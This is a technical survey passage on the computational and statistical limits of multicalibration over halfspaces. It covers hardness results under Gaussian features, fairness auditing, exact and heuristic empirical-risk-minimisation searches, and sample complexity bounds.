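In 2008, Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio gave a learner that uses the Gaussian assumption. It fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, then picks a cut-off that turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no rule. Under a Gaussian distribution, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² approximates any halfspace well enough for the rule's error to be within ε of the best halfspace's. The running time is d^(1/ε²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this as the most efficient algorithm known for the problem.

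For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20^100, or about 10^130 steps. The number of examples needed is far smaller, of order d/ε², or about 2,000 if we ignore constants.

The formula overstates the computation needed when there are so few features. A polynomial of degree 100 in 20 variables has about 3 × 10^22 coefficients, and a fine grid of directions would have roughly (1/ε)^d = 10^20 candidates to try. But multicalibration may need thousands of searches, and with 100 features the polynomial would have about 10^59 coefficients. An ε of 0.1 is also too coarse to guarantee finding the halfspace in the worked example, which beat guessing by 9.5 percentage points.

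Tiegel's lower bound for Gaussian features applies when ε is about 1/√d, and shows that the time must then be nearly exponential in d. Diakonikolas and colleagues cover a much wider range, from about 1/√(d log d) up to 1/(log d)^γ for any γ above 1/2. Assuming that Learning With Errors takes nearly exponential time, they show that the running time must be at least about

d^((1/(ε√log d))^a)

for every a below 2. With a close to 2, the exponent is roughly 1/(ε² log d), compared with 1/ε² for the polynomial method. The two bounds therefore differ mainly by a factor of log d in the exponent. Both papers cover learners that may return any rule.

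Diakonikolas and colleagues' proof doesn't settle whether the problem is easier for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. These have a threshold of zero and contain exactly half of a Gaussian population. The proof uses two halfspaces whose boundaries are not at the origin. They face each other and overlap in a thin slab inside one +1 stripe. Outside the slab exactly one of them is right about each person, and inside it both are nearly always right, so at least one does better than guessing.

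*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, April 2026) closed this gap. Huang and Juba showed that the halfspace x·s ≥ 0 has enough of an advantage by writing the alternating labels as a sum of sine waves and bounding each wave's contribution. Tiegel's proof used the same halfspace, but only for ε of about 1/√d, while theirs covers the full range in Diakonikolas and colleagues' theorem. They state their result for learners that return a halfspace through the origin, although a test on fresh examples would work for any rule. They also prove that it is hard to find the halfspace through the origin with the highest share of +1 labels.

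In all these Gaussian proofs, the best halfspace is barely better than guessing. Tiegel notes that this was true of every known lower bound for Gaussian features, and would like to see hard examples where the best halfspace is more accurate. The existing examples are already relevant to multicalibration, because a halfspace is mildly miscalibrated exactly when it predicts the residuals' signs slightly better than chance.

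### Constant-factor algorithms and convex losses

For Gaussian features, polynomial-time algorithms can achieve error at most C · OPT + ε, where OPT is the best halfspace's error and C is a constant above 1. If OPT is 1% and C is 5, the error is at most about 5%, which is good enough for many purposes.

The same guarantee is nearly useless for residuals. With OPT at 40.5%, as in the worked example, any C above 1.24 allows an error of more than 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Multicalibration needs a learner whose error exceeds OPT by at most a small additive amount. The lower bounds above apply to this kind of learner.

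Another way to save time is to replace the count of mistakes with a convex surrogate loss, a bowl-shaped loss such as logistic loss that standard methods can minimise quickly. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 proof by Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis that, even with Gaussian features, minimising a convex, non-decreasing surrogate cannot guarantee an error below the order of OPT · √log(1/OPT). Ignoring constants, the factor √log(1/OPT) is about 2.1 when OPT is 1% and 3.0 when it is 0.01%.

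The limit arises because a surrogate loss penalises a mistake more heavily the further the person is from the boundary. A few mislabelled people at the extremes can therefore tilt the fitted halfspace away from the best one. Gaussian data contain few extreme points, so the factor grows slowly.

When OPT is close to one half, the factor is below 1 and the limit rules nothing out. But minimising a convex surrogate over halfspaces takes polynomial time, so the hardness theorems apply to it as to any other efficient method. If Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no such surrogate can reliably detect the narrow stripes.

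### Auditing halfspaces

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) studies the related task of auditing a classifier when the features are Gaussian. It uses Kearns and colleagues' measure of unfairness, which weights a group's gap in acceptance rates by the group's size.

They treated the stripes as a classifier's decisions to prove that auditing over general halfspaces is hard. Some halfspace then has a slightly unusual acceptance rate, but no efficient auditor can tell this classifier from one that decides by coin flips and treats every halfspace equally. Auditing is hard even if the auditor only has to say whether an unfair group exists. If we treat the stripes as outcomes instead, it is equally hard to find a halfspace on which a constant prediction of 1/2 is miscalibrated.

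They also found an algorithm for halfspaces through the origin. Such a halfspace contains half the population, so the gap between its members' acceptance rate and the overall rate equals its accuracy at predicting the classifier's decisions, minus one half. If its accuracy is 60%, its members' acceptance rate is ten percentage points above the overall rate; at 40%, it is ten points below. Finding the largest gap is therefore the same as finding the most accurate halfspace, so one can use a learner designed for Gaussian features.

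The equivalence that Kearns and colleagues proved is less useful here because it concerns weak learners. Boosting a weak learner reweights the examples, so the features may no longer be Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by auditing with an accurate learner from the start.

Their algorithm finds a halfspace whose gap is within 2ε of the largest, in time d^(poly(1/ε)), where poly(1/ε) is a fixed power of 1/ε. It is an approximation scheme, meaning it runs in time polynomial in d for any fixed ε, with an exponent that grows as ε shrinks.

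Huang and Juba's 2026 result says that auditing halfspaces through the origin is hard, which seems to contradict this. But the two results cover different accuracies:

| Accuracy ε as the number of features d grows | Auditing halfspaces through the origin |
|---|---|
| stays fixed, for example at 0.05 | polynomial time, by the 2024 scheme |
| shrinks, but no faster than about 1/√log d | no known polynomial-time algorithm, and no proof that none exists |
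| is 1/(log d)^γ or smaller, for some γ above 1/2 | no polynomial-time algorithm, if Learning With Errors is hard |

Huang and Juba also prove that no polynomial-time auditor can always find a group with even a 1/poly(d) fraction of the largest unfairness. This doesn't contradict the scheme either. With ε fixed at 0.05, the scheme may miss every gap smaller than ten percentage points, whereas the auditor they rule out would have to find gaps that shrink as d grows.

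The 2024 paper contrasted an approximation scheme for halfspaces through the origin with a hardness result for general halfspaces. The results differ partly because they concern different accuracies ε, and auditing either class is hard once ε shrinks fast enough.

The scheme is of little practical use even where it runs in polynomial time. If the exponent were only 1/ε², it would be 10,000 at an accuracy of ε = 0.01. The scheme also searches only for groups that contain half the population, and most protected groups are smaller.

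### What the theorems leave open for a single dataset

The theorems describe how running time grows with d, but they give no useful number for any particular d. Diakonikolas and colleagues' lower bound is only about 700,000 steps for d = 20 and ε = 0.1 if we set its unknown constants to 1. A laptop can do that in under a second. The best known algorithms may need far more steps, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

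The positive results for Gaussian features may not apply to a given dataset either, since yes-or-no attributes are not Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods that test whether a dataset has the properties the learners in those results rely on. If the dataset passes the test and the audit finds no large gap, the guarantee holds even if the data are not exactly Gaussian.

The proofs also use artificial labels that alternate in hundreds of stripes along a secret direction, and nothing suggests that hospital readmissions follow such a pattern. In real records, the miscalibrated halfspaces may reflect something simpler, such as a model that underestimates the risk of frail patients, and an ordinary linear fit might find them. The theorems concern only the worst case, so they do not rule this out.

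No efficient test can confirm that a dataset is not one of the hard cases, which are hard precisely because they look like coin flips to every such test. Confidence in a practical learner therefore has to come from its performance on data where the answer is known.

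## Building the learner in practice by empirical risk minimisation

Hansen and colleagues write in their footnote that agnostic learners are "usually easy to construct in practice (via ERM)", but they don't say how. For halfspaces, ERM means finding the halfspace with the smallest error on a sample, where each person's residual sets their weight. Someone who tries to do this has three main options:

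| Method | Recipe | Cost with n people and d features | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | try every way a halfspace can divide the sample | about n^d steps or more | the best halfspace on the sample |
| Integer programming | let a general-purpose solver choose whom to misclassify | unpredictable, exponential at worst | the best halfspace, if the solver finishes |
| Surrogate loss | fit a linear score to the residuals and pick a cut-off | usually under a second | the lowest surrogate loss, which may not give a good halfspace |

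Minimising a surrogate loss is easy to program and quick to run, as the footnote says. But it isn't an agnostic learner as defined earlier, because there is no bound on how much worse its halfspace can be than the best one. The other two methods find the best halfspace on the sample, but only when the sample is small or there are few features.

### Trying every halfspace

Halfspaces can divide a sample in only finitely many ways. With two features, we can shift and turn any dividing line, without moving it past anyone, until it runs through two people. So we only need to try the line through every pair of people. A tiny tilt can put each member of the pair on either side, so we can count both as correctly classified. With d features, we try the boundary through every set of d people.

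He and Little (2023) proved in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that this search always finds the smallest number of errors. They also showed how to list every possible division of a sample, which solves the problem for any objective, including the sum of residuals that multicalibration needs. Both results assume that no boundary passes through more than d people. Ages in whole years and yes-or-no markers break this assumption, so the method suits continuous measurements better than typical fairness data.

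With 150 examples and three features, the algorithm has 551,300 boundaries to try and takes at most 1.2 seconds. Its running time grows as n^(d+1), so a single search would take over three hours with 1,500 examples and nearly four years with 15,000.

A much faster exact method is unlikely. In *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026) give hardness results for finding the halfspace with the largest excess of red points over blue. If red points are people with the outcome, blue points are people without it, and every prediction is 0.5, the sum of residuals in a halfspace is half its excess of red over blue. For other predictions the two colours have different weights, and Munteanu et al. note that their hardness results extend to weighted points.

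The best exact algorithms take about n^d steps. Munteanu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the exponent d, assuming a well-known conjecture in geometry. With two features, the conjecture says that checking whether any three of n points lie on one line takes about n² steps. The proof replaces each point with a red point and a blue point, placed very close to it on opposite sides. A pair adds nothing to a halfspace's score if both points are inside, because they cancel, but it can add one if the boundary runs between them. Some line always runs between the points of any two pairs, but a line can do this for three pairs only if the three original points lie on a line. A fast algorithm for finding the best halfspace would therefore also detect such triples quickly.

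An approximate search takes much less time. If we accept a halfspace whose excess is within εn of the largest, the time is about 1/ε^d plus one pass over the data, whatever the sample size. The same conjecture implies that this exponent can't be improved either. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of steps are roughly as follows:

| Features | Boundaries through d of 1,000 people | Approximate search with ε = 0.02 |
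|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 170 million | 125,000 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^12 | 300 million |
| 10 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^17 |
| 20 | 3 × 10^41 | 10^34 |

In the worked example from the section on the procedure, the residuals in the miscalibrated halfspace sum to 40 in a level set of 1,000 people, or 0.04 per person. A search with ε = 0.02 would find a halfspace whose residuals sum to at least 20. The search is practical for up to about five features but not for ten. Munteanu and colleagues note that their bounds do not rule out an algorithm whose time grows as 2^(1/ε) times a polynomial in d, but for ε = 0.02, 2^(1/ε) is about 10^15.

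### Data with only a few yes-or-no attributes

Exact search is easier if every feature is a yes-or-no attribute. Four attributes divide the population into only 16 types of people, so a program can add up the residuals for each type once and then use only those totals. The number of halfspaces is also limited. With two attributes there are 16 possible groups, and 14 of them are halfspaces. The other two are the people with exactly one of the attributes and the people with both or neither.

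*Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) notes that the number of halfspaces over n yes-or-no attributes remains unknown in general, but mathematicians have counted them for small n. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the totals under *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*:

| Attributes | Distinct halfspaces |
|---|---|
| 3 | 104 |
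| 4 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 94,572 |
| 6 | 15,028,134 |
| 7 | 8,378,070,864 |

These include the empty group and the whole population. We can check the figure for four attributes against another entry, *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, which treats two halfspaces as the same if swapping "yes" and "no" for some attributes turns one into the other. It lists 150 classes. A standard counting rule says that the number of classes equals the average number of halfspaces that a swap leaves unchanged, taken over all 16 possible swaps. A swap leaves a halfspace unchanged only if membership doesn't depend on the swapped attributes. One swap changes no attributes, four change one, six change two, four change three and one changes all four, so the average is

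(1 · 1,882 + 4 · 104 + 6 · 14 + 4 · 4 + 1 · 2) / 16 = 2,400 / 16 = 150,

which agrees with the entry.

With ten level sets and four attributes, a complete search computes 18,820 sums, which takes a fraction of a second. Six attributes need about 150 million sums, which is still manageable. But each race category needs its own binary attribute, so a realistic list of protected attributes soon becomes too long for a complete search. With four attributes, one could instead calibrate each of the 16 types separately, which would cover every group that the attributes can define. Searching over halfspaces is more useful when some types have too few members to calibrate on their own.

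### Integer programming

An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To search for a halfspace this way, give each person i a label ℓ_i, equal to +1 if their residual r_i is positive and −1 if it is negative, and an unknown z_i that is 1 if the halfspace misclassifies them. The solver chooses the weights w, the threshold t and all the z_i to

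minimise Σ |r_i| · z_i
subject to ℓ_i · (w·x_i − t) ≥ 1 − M · z_i for every person i,

where M is a large constant. If z_i is 0, the constraint forces person i onto the correct side. If z_i is 1, the right-hand side is so negative that the constraint has no effect.

Solvers usually begin by letting each z_i take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear program. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the weighted error of every halfspace. The solver then sets one z_i to 0 and to 1 in turn, solves the two smaller problems, and continues branching. It drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the error of the best halfspace found so far. If the solver runs out of branches, it has proved that its halfspace is the best. If we stop it early, we still get a halfspace and a bound on how much better any other could be. A surrogate fit doesn't provide that bound.

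The limit is almost useless at first, because setting all the weights and the threshold to 0 and every z_i to 1/M satisfies all the constraints and gives a limit close to zero error. The solver must usually fix many of the z_i before the limit becomes useful. This is especially a problem for residuals, where even the best halfspace may have a weighted error of about 40%.

He and Little compared an integer-programming solver with their own algorithm and with a specialised branching method that Nguyen and Sanner published in 2013. The solver was faster than the branching method on small datasets, but its running time was less predictable than the other two methods'. They estimated that the branching method could take 10^10 seconds, or over 300 years, on the 150 examples that their own algorithm handles in 1.2 seconds. These results don't suggest that integer programming would be easy on a fairness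 dataset with tens of thousands of people.

### Fitting a linear score

Most practitioners would use a surrogate loss. Kearns and colleagues did so in both their learner and their auditor. Their heuristic for cost-sensitive classification has three steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the cost of leaving a person out.
2. Fit another that predicts the cost of including them.
3. Include everyone for whom including them has the lower predicted cost.

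The difference between two linear functions is linear, so the result is always a halfspace. If the two regressions use the same features, subtracting one least-squares fit from the other gives the same answer as fitting the difference in costs directly, so one regression is enough.

For calibration, the loss is 0 for leaving a person out of the group and v − y, the negative of their residual, for including them. The heuristic becomes an ordinary regression of the residuals on the features, and the group consists of everyone with a positive predicted residual. Reversing the signs, as before, finds groups whose predictions are too high. With 100,000 people and 20 features, a regression takes about 40 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second.

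It helps to try every cut-off on the fitted score, instead of only zero. Let s(x) be the score, let R be the difference between its largest and smallest values, and suppose the residuals average to zero. The average of s(x) times the residual then equals R times the average, over all cut-offs, of the quantity

E[ 1{s(x) ≥ cut-off} · (y − v) ].

At least one cut-off must do as well as the average. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and their average product with the residuals is 0.01, some cut-off gives a halfspace with an error of at least 0.01. So whenever the regression finds a relationship between the features and the residuals, trying the cut-offs will find a miscalibrated halfspace. Sorting people by score makes the search quick.

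The reverse isn't true, since a halfspace can be miscalibrated even if the regression finds nothing. Surrogates can also find a relationship but choose a poor halfspace. He and Little compared exhaustive search with a support vector machine, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis on six small datasets. Exhaustive search had a training accuracy 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher than the best of the other three. A loss of four points would matter little for the halfspace in the worked example, which beats guessing by 9.5 points, but it could cause the learner to miss one that beats guessing by only three. The best linear rule was right at least 77% of the time on these datasets, so they may be a poor guide to residuals, which are much harder to predict.

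### Two cases in which the fit finds nothing

Suppose there is only one feature, x, and everyone has the same prediction:

| x | Share of people | Average residual | Share × x × residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.05 | +0.09 | −0.045 |
| −1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | +0.045 |
| 1 | 0.45 | +0.10 | +0.045 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.045 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the regression slope is zero, and so is the intercept. But people with x above 0 make up half the population, and their average residual is

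(0.45 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.09) / 0.5 = 0.081.

The predictions for half the population are therefore too low by eight percentage points on average, but the regression does not detect this error. The people with x = 10 or x = −10 are only a tenth of the population, but each has ten times as much influence on the slope as someone with x = 1 or x = −1.

Switching to another common loss doesn't help. Logistic regression, for example, minimises

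Σ |r_i| · φ(ℓ_i · s(x_i)),

where φ is a convex function that decreases as the score agrees more strongly with the label. If we start from a score of zero for everyone and change the slope slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the sum of x_i · r_i, which is zero here. For a convex loss, a point where small changes make no difference is a minimum. Exponential loss gives the same result, and so does a support vector machine, which prefers small weights when several solutions are equally good. This failure is more basic than the proved limit of convex surrogates described in the previous section, because the fit doesn't find even a poor halfspace.

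The fit can also fail without extreme values. In the earlier example with race and gender, the residuals average to zero within each race and each gender, so a linear fit to the two markers is again zero. Yet the predictor overestimates risk by ten percentage points for black women, who form a halfspace. Given only the two markers, the regression heuristic of Kearns and colleagues would find this error only by luck.

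The search can also miss miscalibration because of the base model. If the base model is a logistic regression, its training residuals are uncorrelated with every feature it uses, so a linear search using the same features on the whole population will find nothing. Searching one level set at a time can reveal errors that cancel across level sets.

### Ways to improve the search

The simplest improvement is to check every named group directly in each round, along with whatever the linear fit finds. This takes one average per group and level set, and it would find the group of black women in the example. Since the aim is to protect the named groups, there is no reason to rely on a heuristic to find them.

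One can also try every threshold on each feature separately. This is an exact search over the halfspaces that use only one feature, and after sorting it takes a single pass over the data per feature. It would find the group with x above 0, as well as any miscalibrated group of people above or below a certain age.

Measuring x in different units makes no difference because the regression adjusts its slope to compensate, but capping extreme values helps. If we replace 10 with 2 and −10 with −2, the slope becomes 0.072/1.3, or about 0.055, and the heuristic selects the people with x above 0. Adding products of features lets a linear fit detect combinations, such as a marker that is 1 only for black women. Eighteen attributes have 153 pairs, so this remains practical. The resulting group may no longer be a halfspace over the original features, but the multicalibration loop can still use it.

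Another option is a bounded loss, which limits how much an extreme value can count. For example, one can look for the slope w that maximises the average of the residual times tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. In the example, this average is

0.09 · tanh(w) − 0.009 · tanh(10w),

which rises towards 0.081 as w grows. A program that improves w in small steps will climb towards this value from a start of w = 0.5, but it will never leave w = 0, where the curve is flat. Bounded losses aren't convex, so they can have several such sticking points. The usual remedy is to restart from many random weights, but with many features no practical number of restarts guarantees success.

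Running several of these methods together is worthwhile because evaluating a candidate halfspace is much easier than finding one. The program computes each candidate's average residual on data none of the methods has used and keeps the candidate with the largest error. Different convex losses add little variety when they all return zero, so extra candidates should come from capped features, products, single-feature thresholds and bounded losses.

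### Why a rough search can be enough

The loop can make progress without finding the best halfspace. In the worked example, the best halfspace contains 400 people with an average residual of +0.1, and the other 600 people in the level set average −0.067. Suppose a heuristic instead returns a group of 500, with 300 people from the halfspace and 200 from outside it, and the residuals in each part match that part's average. The residuals in this group add up to 30 − 13.3 = 16.7, an average of 0.033. Correcting the group lowers the total squared error by about 0.56, roughly a seventh of the reduction of 4 from correcting the best halfspace. The loop then searches again, so a poor learner may mean more rounds, each of which takes time and data.

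Fresh data also protect against false alarms. If the group has 5,000 members in a new sample, the standard error of their average residual is about 0.006, so an average of 0.033 is very unlikely to be due to chance. This check works for any heuristic, though it can't reveal groups that the heuristic missed.

### The regression heuristic on real data

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed test of a heuristic search over halfspaces. It studies false positive rates rather than calibration. A group's false positive rate is the proportion of its members without the outcome for whom the classifier predicts it. The groups are again halfspaces over the protected attributes. As before, each group's gap is weighted by the group's share of the population, but only members without the outcome count towards that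 share.

The method of Kearns and colleagues is a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner picks a halfspace classifier that balances accuracy against penalties for the unfairly treated groups found so far. The auditor then looks for the group that the average of all the learner's classifiers treats most unfairly. The final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers from all rounds. With exact learners, the players would eventually reach the best tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, but Kearns and colleagues used the regression heuristic for both players, so that guarantee no longer applied.

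They also trained classifiers to equalise false positive rates only across groups defined by a single protected attribute, and audited those classifiers for unfairness towards groups defined by halfspaces.

| Dataset | Examples | Outcome | Protected attributes | Convergence | Single-attribute training, audited on halfspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | high violent crime in a US community | 18 | after thousands of rounds | much less fair |
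| Law School | 2,053 | passing the bar exam | 4 | after thousands of rounds | almost as fair |
| Student | 396 | course performance | 5 | less clear | much less fair |
| Adult | 2,021 | income of at least $50,000 | 3 | none after 180,000 rounds | much less fair |

The method produced a range of classifiers to choose from, even without converging. On Communities and Crime, where the examples are communities instead of people, unfairness fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. An unfairness of 0.026 could mean a gap of 26 percentage points for a group whose low-crime members make up a tenth of all communities. In earlier experiments by the same researchers on this data, the auditor found no unfairness once the error rate reached about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. On Student, the method removed all the unfairness that the auditor could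 detect while lowering accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The comparison with single-attribute training supports the case for wider classes. Except on Student, making a classifier fairer on single attributes also made it fairer on halfspaces, but usually by less than training on halfspaces did. On Student, single-attribute training reduced the unfairness towards halfspaces to 0.002 at best and added more than three percentage points to the error rate. Law School's short list of attributes doesn't explain its good result, because Adult has even fewer attributes and showed a large gap. Kearns and colleagues didn't plot the reverse comparison, which would show whether training on halfspaces protects single-attribute groups as well as training on those groups directly. That question is closer to the one Hansen and colleagues asked.

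The study also gives direct evidence that the heuristics missed better solutions. At the same measured unfairness towards halfspaces, a few classifiers from single-attribute training were slightly more accurate than any the halfspace method found. Kearns and colleagues point out that this could not happen with exact learners. They measured everything on the training data, so the results don't show how fair the classifiers would be to new people.

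To test whether their auditor was overlooking unfair groups, they ran a brute-force search alongside it on the Communities and Crime dataset. They protected only two attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and tried 400 combinations of weights with the threshold fixed at zero. Before any correction, the largest unfairness was 0.028, and 61% of the combinations exceeded 0.02. Training used only the regression heuristic, and in the early rounds the direction of the bias alternated between mostly white and mostly black communities. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest unfairness the brute-force search found was below 0.0028.

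This is good evidence that the heuristic worked on these two attributes, although the search covered fewer than 400 distinct groups. With a threshold of zero, doubling both weights gives the same halfspace, so many of the combinations were duplicates. An exact search over two attributes and 1,994 communities would have required trying only about two million lines. Neither search is feasible for all 18 attributes, so the study couldn't check the auditor in the setting where a heuristic is most needed.

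## How much data the wider class needs and how to check the result

A predictor can be calibrated on every halfspace in its training sample and still be miscalibrated on new people. More data reduces this risk, and in 2026 theorists largely settled how many examples a class of groups requires. They also showed that measuring the error of a finished predictor can take more computation than training one. An audit of halfspaces therefore has to rely on searches that may miss errors.

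### How the sample bounds improved

Let ε be the largest multicalibration error we will accept. In theory, the early algorithms that search a large class through a learner need a very large number of examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts the guarantee for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues to the error measure used here, and gets about 1/ε⁷ examples. Two later methods of this type, from Gopalan, Kim and colleagues in 2022 and Globus-Harris and colleagues in 2023, need about 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε¹⁰. For ε = 0.05, even 1/ε⁷ is 1.28 billion. These are proven upper limits on the data needed, and Hansen and colleagues got useful results from the original algorithm with far less.

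Algorithms that go through a list of all the groups needed fewer examples, only about 1/ε⁴ by 2022. In April 2026, Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that about 1/ε³ examples are enough for a finite class, and that no method can always succeed with fewer.

The exponent is 3 because estimating one outcome rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² people, and a predictor that is accurate to within ε may need about 1/ε different values. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε² people, because a predictor can give everyone the population average. To prove that multicalibration has no such shortcut, Collina and colleagues constructed about 1/ε types of people whose true probabilities rise in small steps. They then found a small collection of groups on which a predictor can be calibrated only if it is close to the true probability for nearly every type.

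The shortcut still partly works when there are very few groups. With k groups, predicting the observed rate for each of the 2^k combinations of group memberships takes about 2^k/ε² examples. At ε = 0.05, this is 6,400 examples for four groups, slightly less than 1/ε³ = 8,000, but over 400 million for 20 groups.

Collina and colleagues obtained a randomised predictor, which draws a new probability each time someone uses it, so a patient could get two different risk scores on the same day. Drawing once and keeping the result can make the predictor miscalibrated. Suppose half the population never has the outcome and the other half always does. For each person in the first half, a randomised predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3, and outputs 2/3 the rest of the time. For each person in the second half, it outputs 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 the rest of the time. This predictor is calibrated,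 because a third of the people given 1/3 have the outcome, as do two thirds of those given 2/3. But if everyone in each half is identical and must get one fixed prediction, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, solved this problem without increasing the amount of data beyond logarithmic factors. Their algorithm first estimates the outcome rate for each type of person in the sample, with a narrow interval for common types and a wide one for rare types. It then restricts the random predictions to values near these intervals. Fixing the remaining random choices does little harm, because they vary widely only for types too rare to affect the total much. For a class of |G| groups, their algorithm needs about

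(1/ε + log|G|) / ε²

examples. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, so adding more groups to the list requires little extra data.

### What an ERM oracle costs

Neither of the 2026 algorithms can list infinitely many halfspaces. Noarov and Roth's method can work from a cover, a finite list that contains a close match for every group in the class, but for halfspaces over many features the cover is itself far too long to list. In October 2026, Okoroafor gave an algorithm that uses only an ERM oracle. If d is the VC dimension of the class, the two approaches need about

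- d/ε³ examples with an ERM oracle, and
- 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples with a cover that the learner can list.

The extra factor of 1/ε on the d term comes from the absolute values in the definition of multicalibration error. For one group, let b_v be the average inside the absolute value at predicted value v. The group's error is then

Σ_v |b_v| = max over σ of Σ_v σ_v b_v,

where σ assigns a sign, +1 or −1, to each predicted value. Once we fix the signs, one ERM call finds the worst group, since we only have to multiply each person's residual by the sign for their prediction. But a predictor with 21 values has 2²¹, or about two million, possible sign patterns.

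Okoroafor's algorithm uses a small selection of patterns instead, taken from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. For four predicted values, the patterns are

+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

and their opposites, which makes eight out of a possible 16. Suppose a group has b = (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01). Its true error is 0.04, but each of the eight patterns gives either 0.02 or −0.02, so the algorithm sees only half of the error. For m predicted values, the best pattern in the selection always finds at least 1/√m of the true error.

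The algorithm must therefore reduce the observed error to ε/√m. Statistical error is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so this takes m times as much data. Since m is about 1/ε, the term d/ε² becomes d/ε³.

Okoroafor also proved that some classes require this extra data. The proof uses about 1/ε blocks, each with about d types of people. Each type's true probability is slightly above or slightly below its block's common centre, and the learner doesn't know which direction. A few groups in the class depend on these hidden directions, and a predictor can be calibrated on those groups only if it gets most of the directions right. A learner that could list the class would find these groups and could use them to work out the directions. But the ERM oracle never returns these groups, because the class also contains a huge number of random groups, and one of those scores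 at least as well on any request a learner could make without already knowing the directions. The learner therefore has to estimate about d/ε directions from data, using about 1/ε² examples for each.

This lower bound holds under three conditions. The VC dimension must be at least about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and at most some fixed power of 1/ε. The learner may make only polynomially many ERM calls, since trying every sign pattern would reduce the number of samples needed back to 1/ε³ + d/ε². It must also have no information about the class except what the oracle returns. The third condition does not hold for halfspaces, because their definition is known. It remains open whether a method could use their geometry to avoid needing the extra samples.

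### The numbers for halfspaces

Thirty features give halfspaces a VC dimension of 31. With ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors apart from the log|G| term, the formulas give:

| Class and method | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 named groups, listed | 1/ε³ + ln(20)/ε² | 9,200 |
| Halfspaces over 30 features, listed through a cover | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 20,400 |
| Halfspaces over 30 features, with an ERM oracle | d/ε³ | 248,000 |

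These figures are orders of growth, so they aren't suitable for deciding how much data to collect. The unknown constants could easily change each one by a factor of ten or more, and real data may be much easier than the worst case. The figures are still useful for comparing methods. With a list, halfspaces need only about twice as much data as 20 named groups, because both share the 1/ε³ term. This ratio shrinks with ε, falling to about 1.3 at ε = 0.01. With an ERM oracle, halfspaces need 27 times as much data as the named groups at ε = 0.05 and about 30 times as much at ε = 0.01. All five of Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets have fewer than 248,000 examples.

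Neither method for halfspaces is currently practical. A cover fine enough for ε = 0.05 would have about 20³¹, or 10⁴⁰, members. The oracle-based algorithm makes about d/ε⁶, or two billion, ERM calls, which would take over six years on one processor at a tenth of a second each. Calls that fast would have to use a heuristic, because exact ERM over 30 features is computationally infeasible.

Small groups need much more data under either method, because ε limits a group's error multiplied by its share of the population. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for a group that makes up 5% of the population, ε would have to be 0.0025, and 1/ε³ would be 64 million.

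A weaker goal, calibrated multiaccuracy, needs less data. It requires the right average in each group but calibration only over the whole population. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, proved that it needs about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 examples. For the 20 named groups, this is about 3,000 instead of 9,200. Randomness does help here, since a predictor that always gives the same person the same probability needs about 5,400. But calibrated multiaccuracy is too weak to protect the named groups, as explained in the section on the procedure.

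### Estimating the error of a finished predictor

To check a finished predictor, a regulator could compute its multicalibration error on a new sample, but this requires finding the worst group and the best signs together. For a given group, the best signs are those of its errors b_v, and for given signs, one ERM call finds the worst group. Alternating between these two steps never lowers the estimate, but it can stop at a group that isn't the worst.

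Okoroafor proved that this joint search is NP-hard for some classes, even when ERM takes only linear time. The proof starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Each point becomes a predicted value, and the sign for that value gives the point's side. The proof constructs the class so that the best group for a given sign pattern collects exactly the links that the division cuts. Finding the multicalibration error would therefore solve MAX-CUT. Even getting within a certain constant factor of the best cut was already known to be NP-hard, so approximating the error that closely is hard too.

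For these classes, an efficient algorithm with an ERM oracle can learn a multicalibrated predictor. However, no efficient algorithm can reliably measure the error of a predictor supplied by someone else unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly.

A stricter standard called swap multicalibration is easier to measure. It lets the worst group differ from one predicted value to the next:

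swap error = Σ_v max over c in C of | E[ c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v) ] |.

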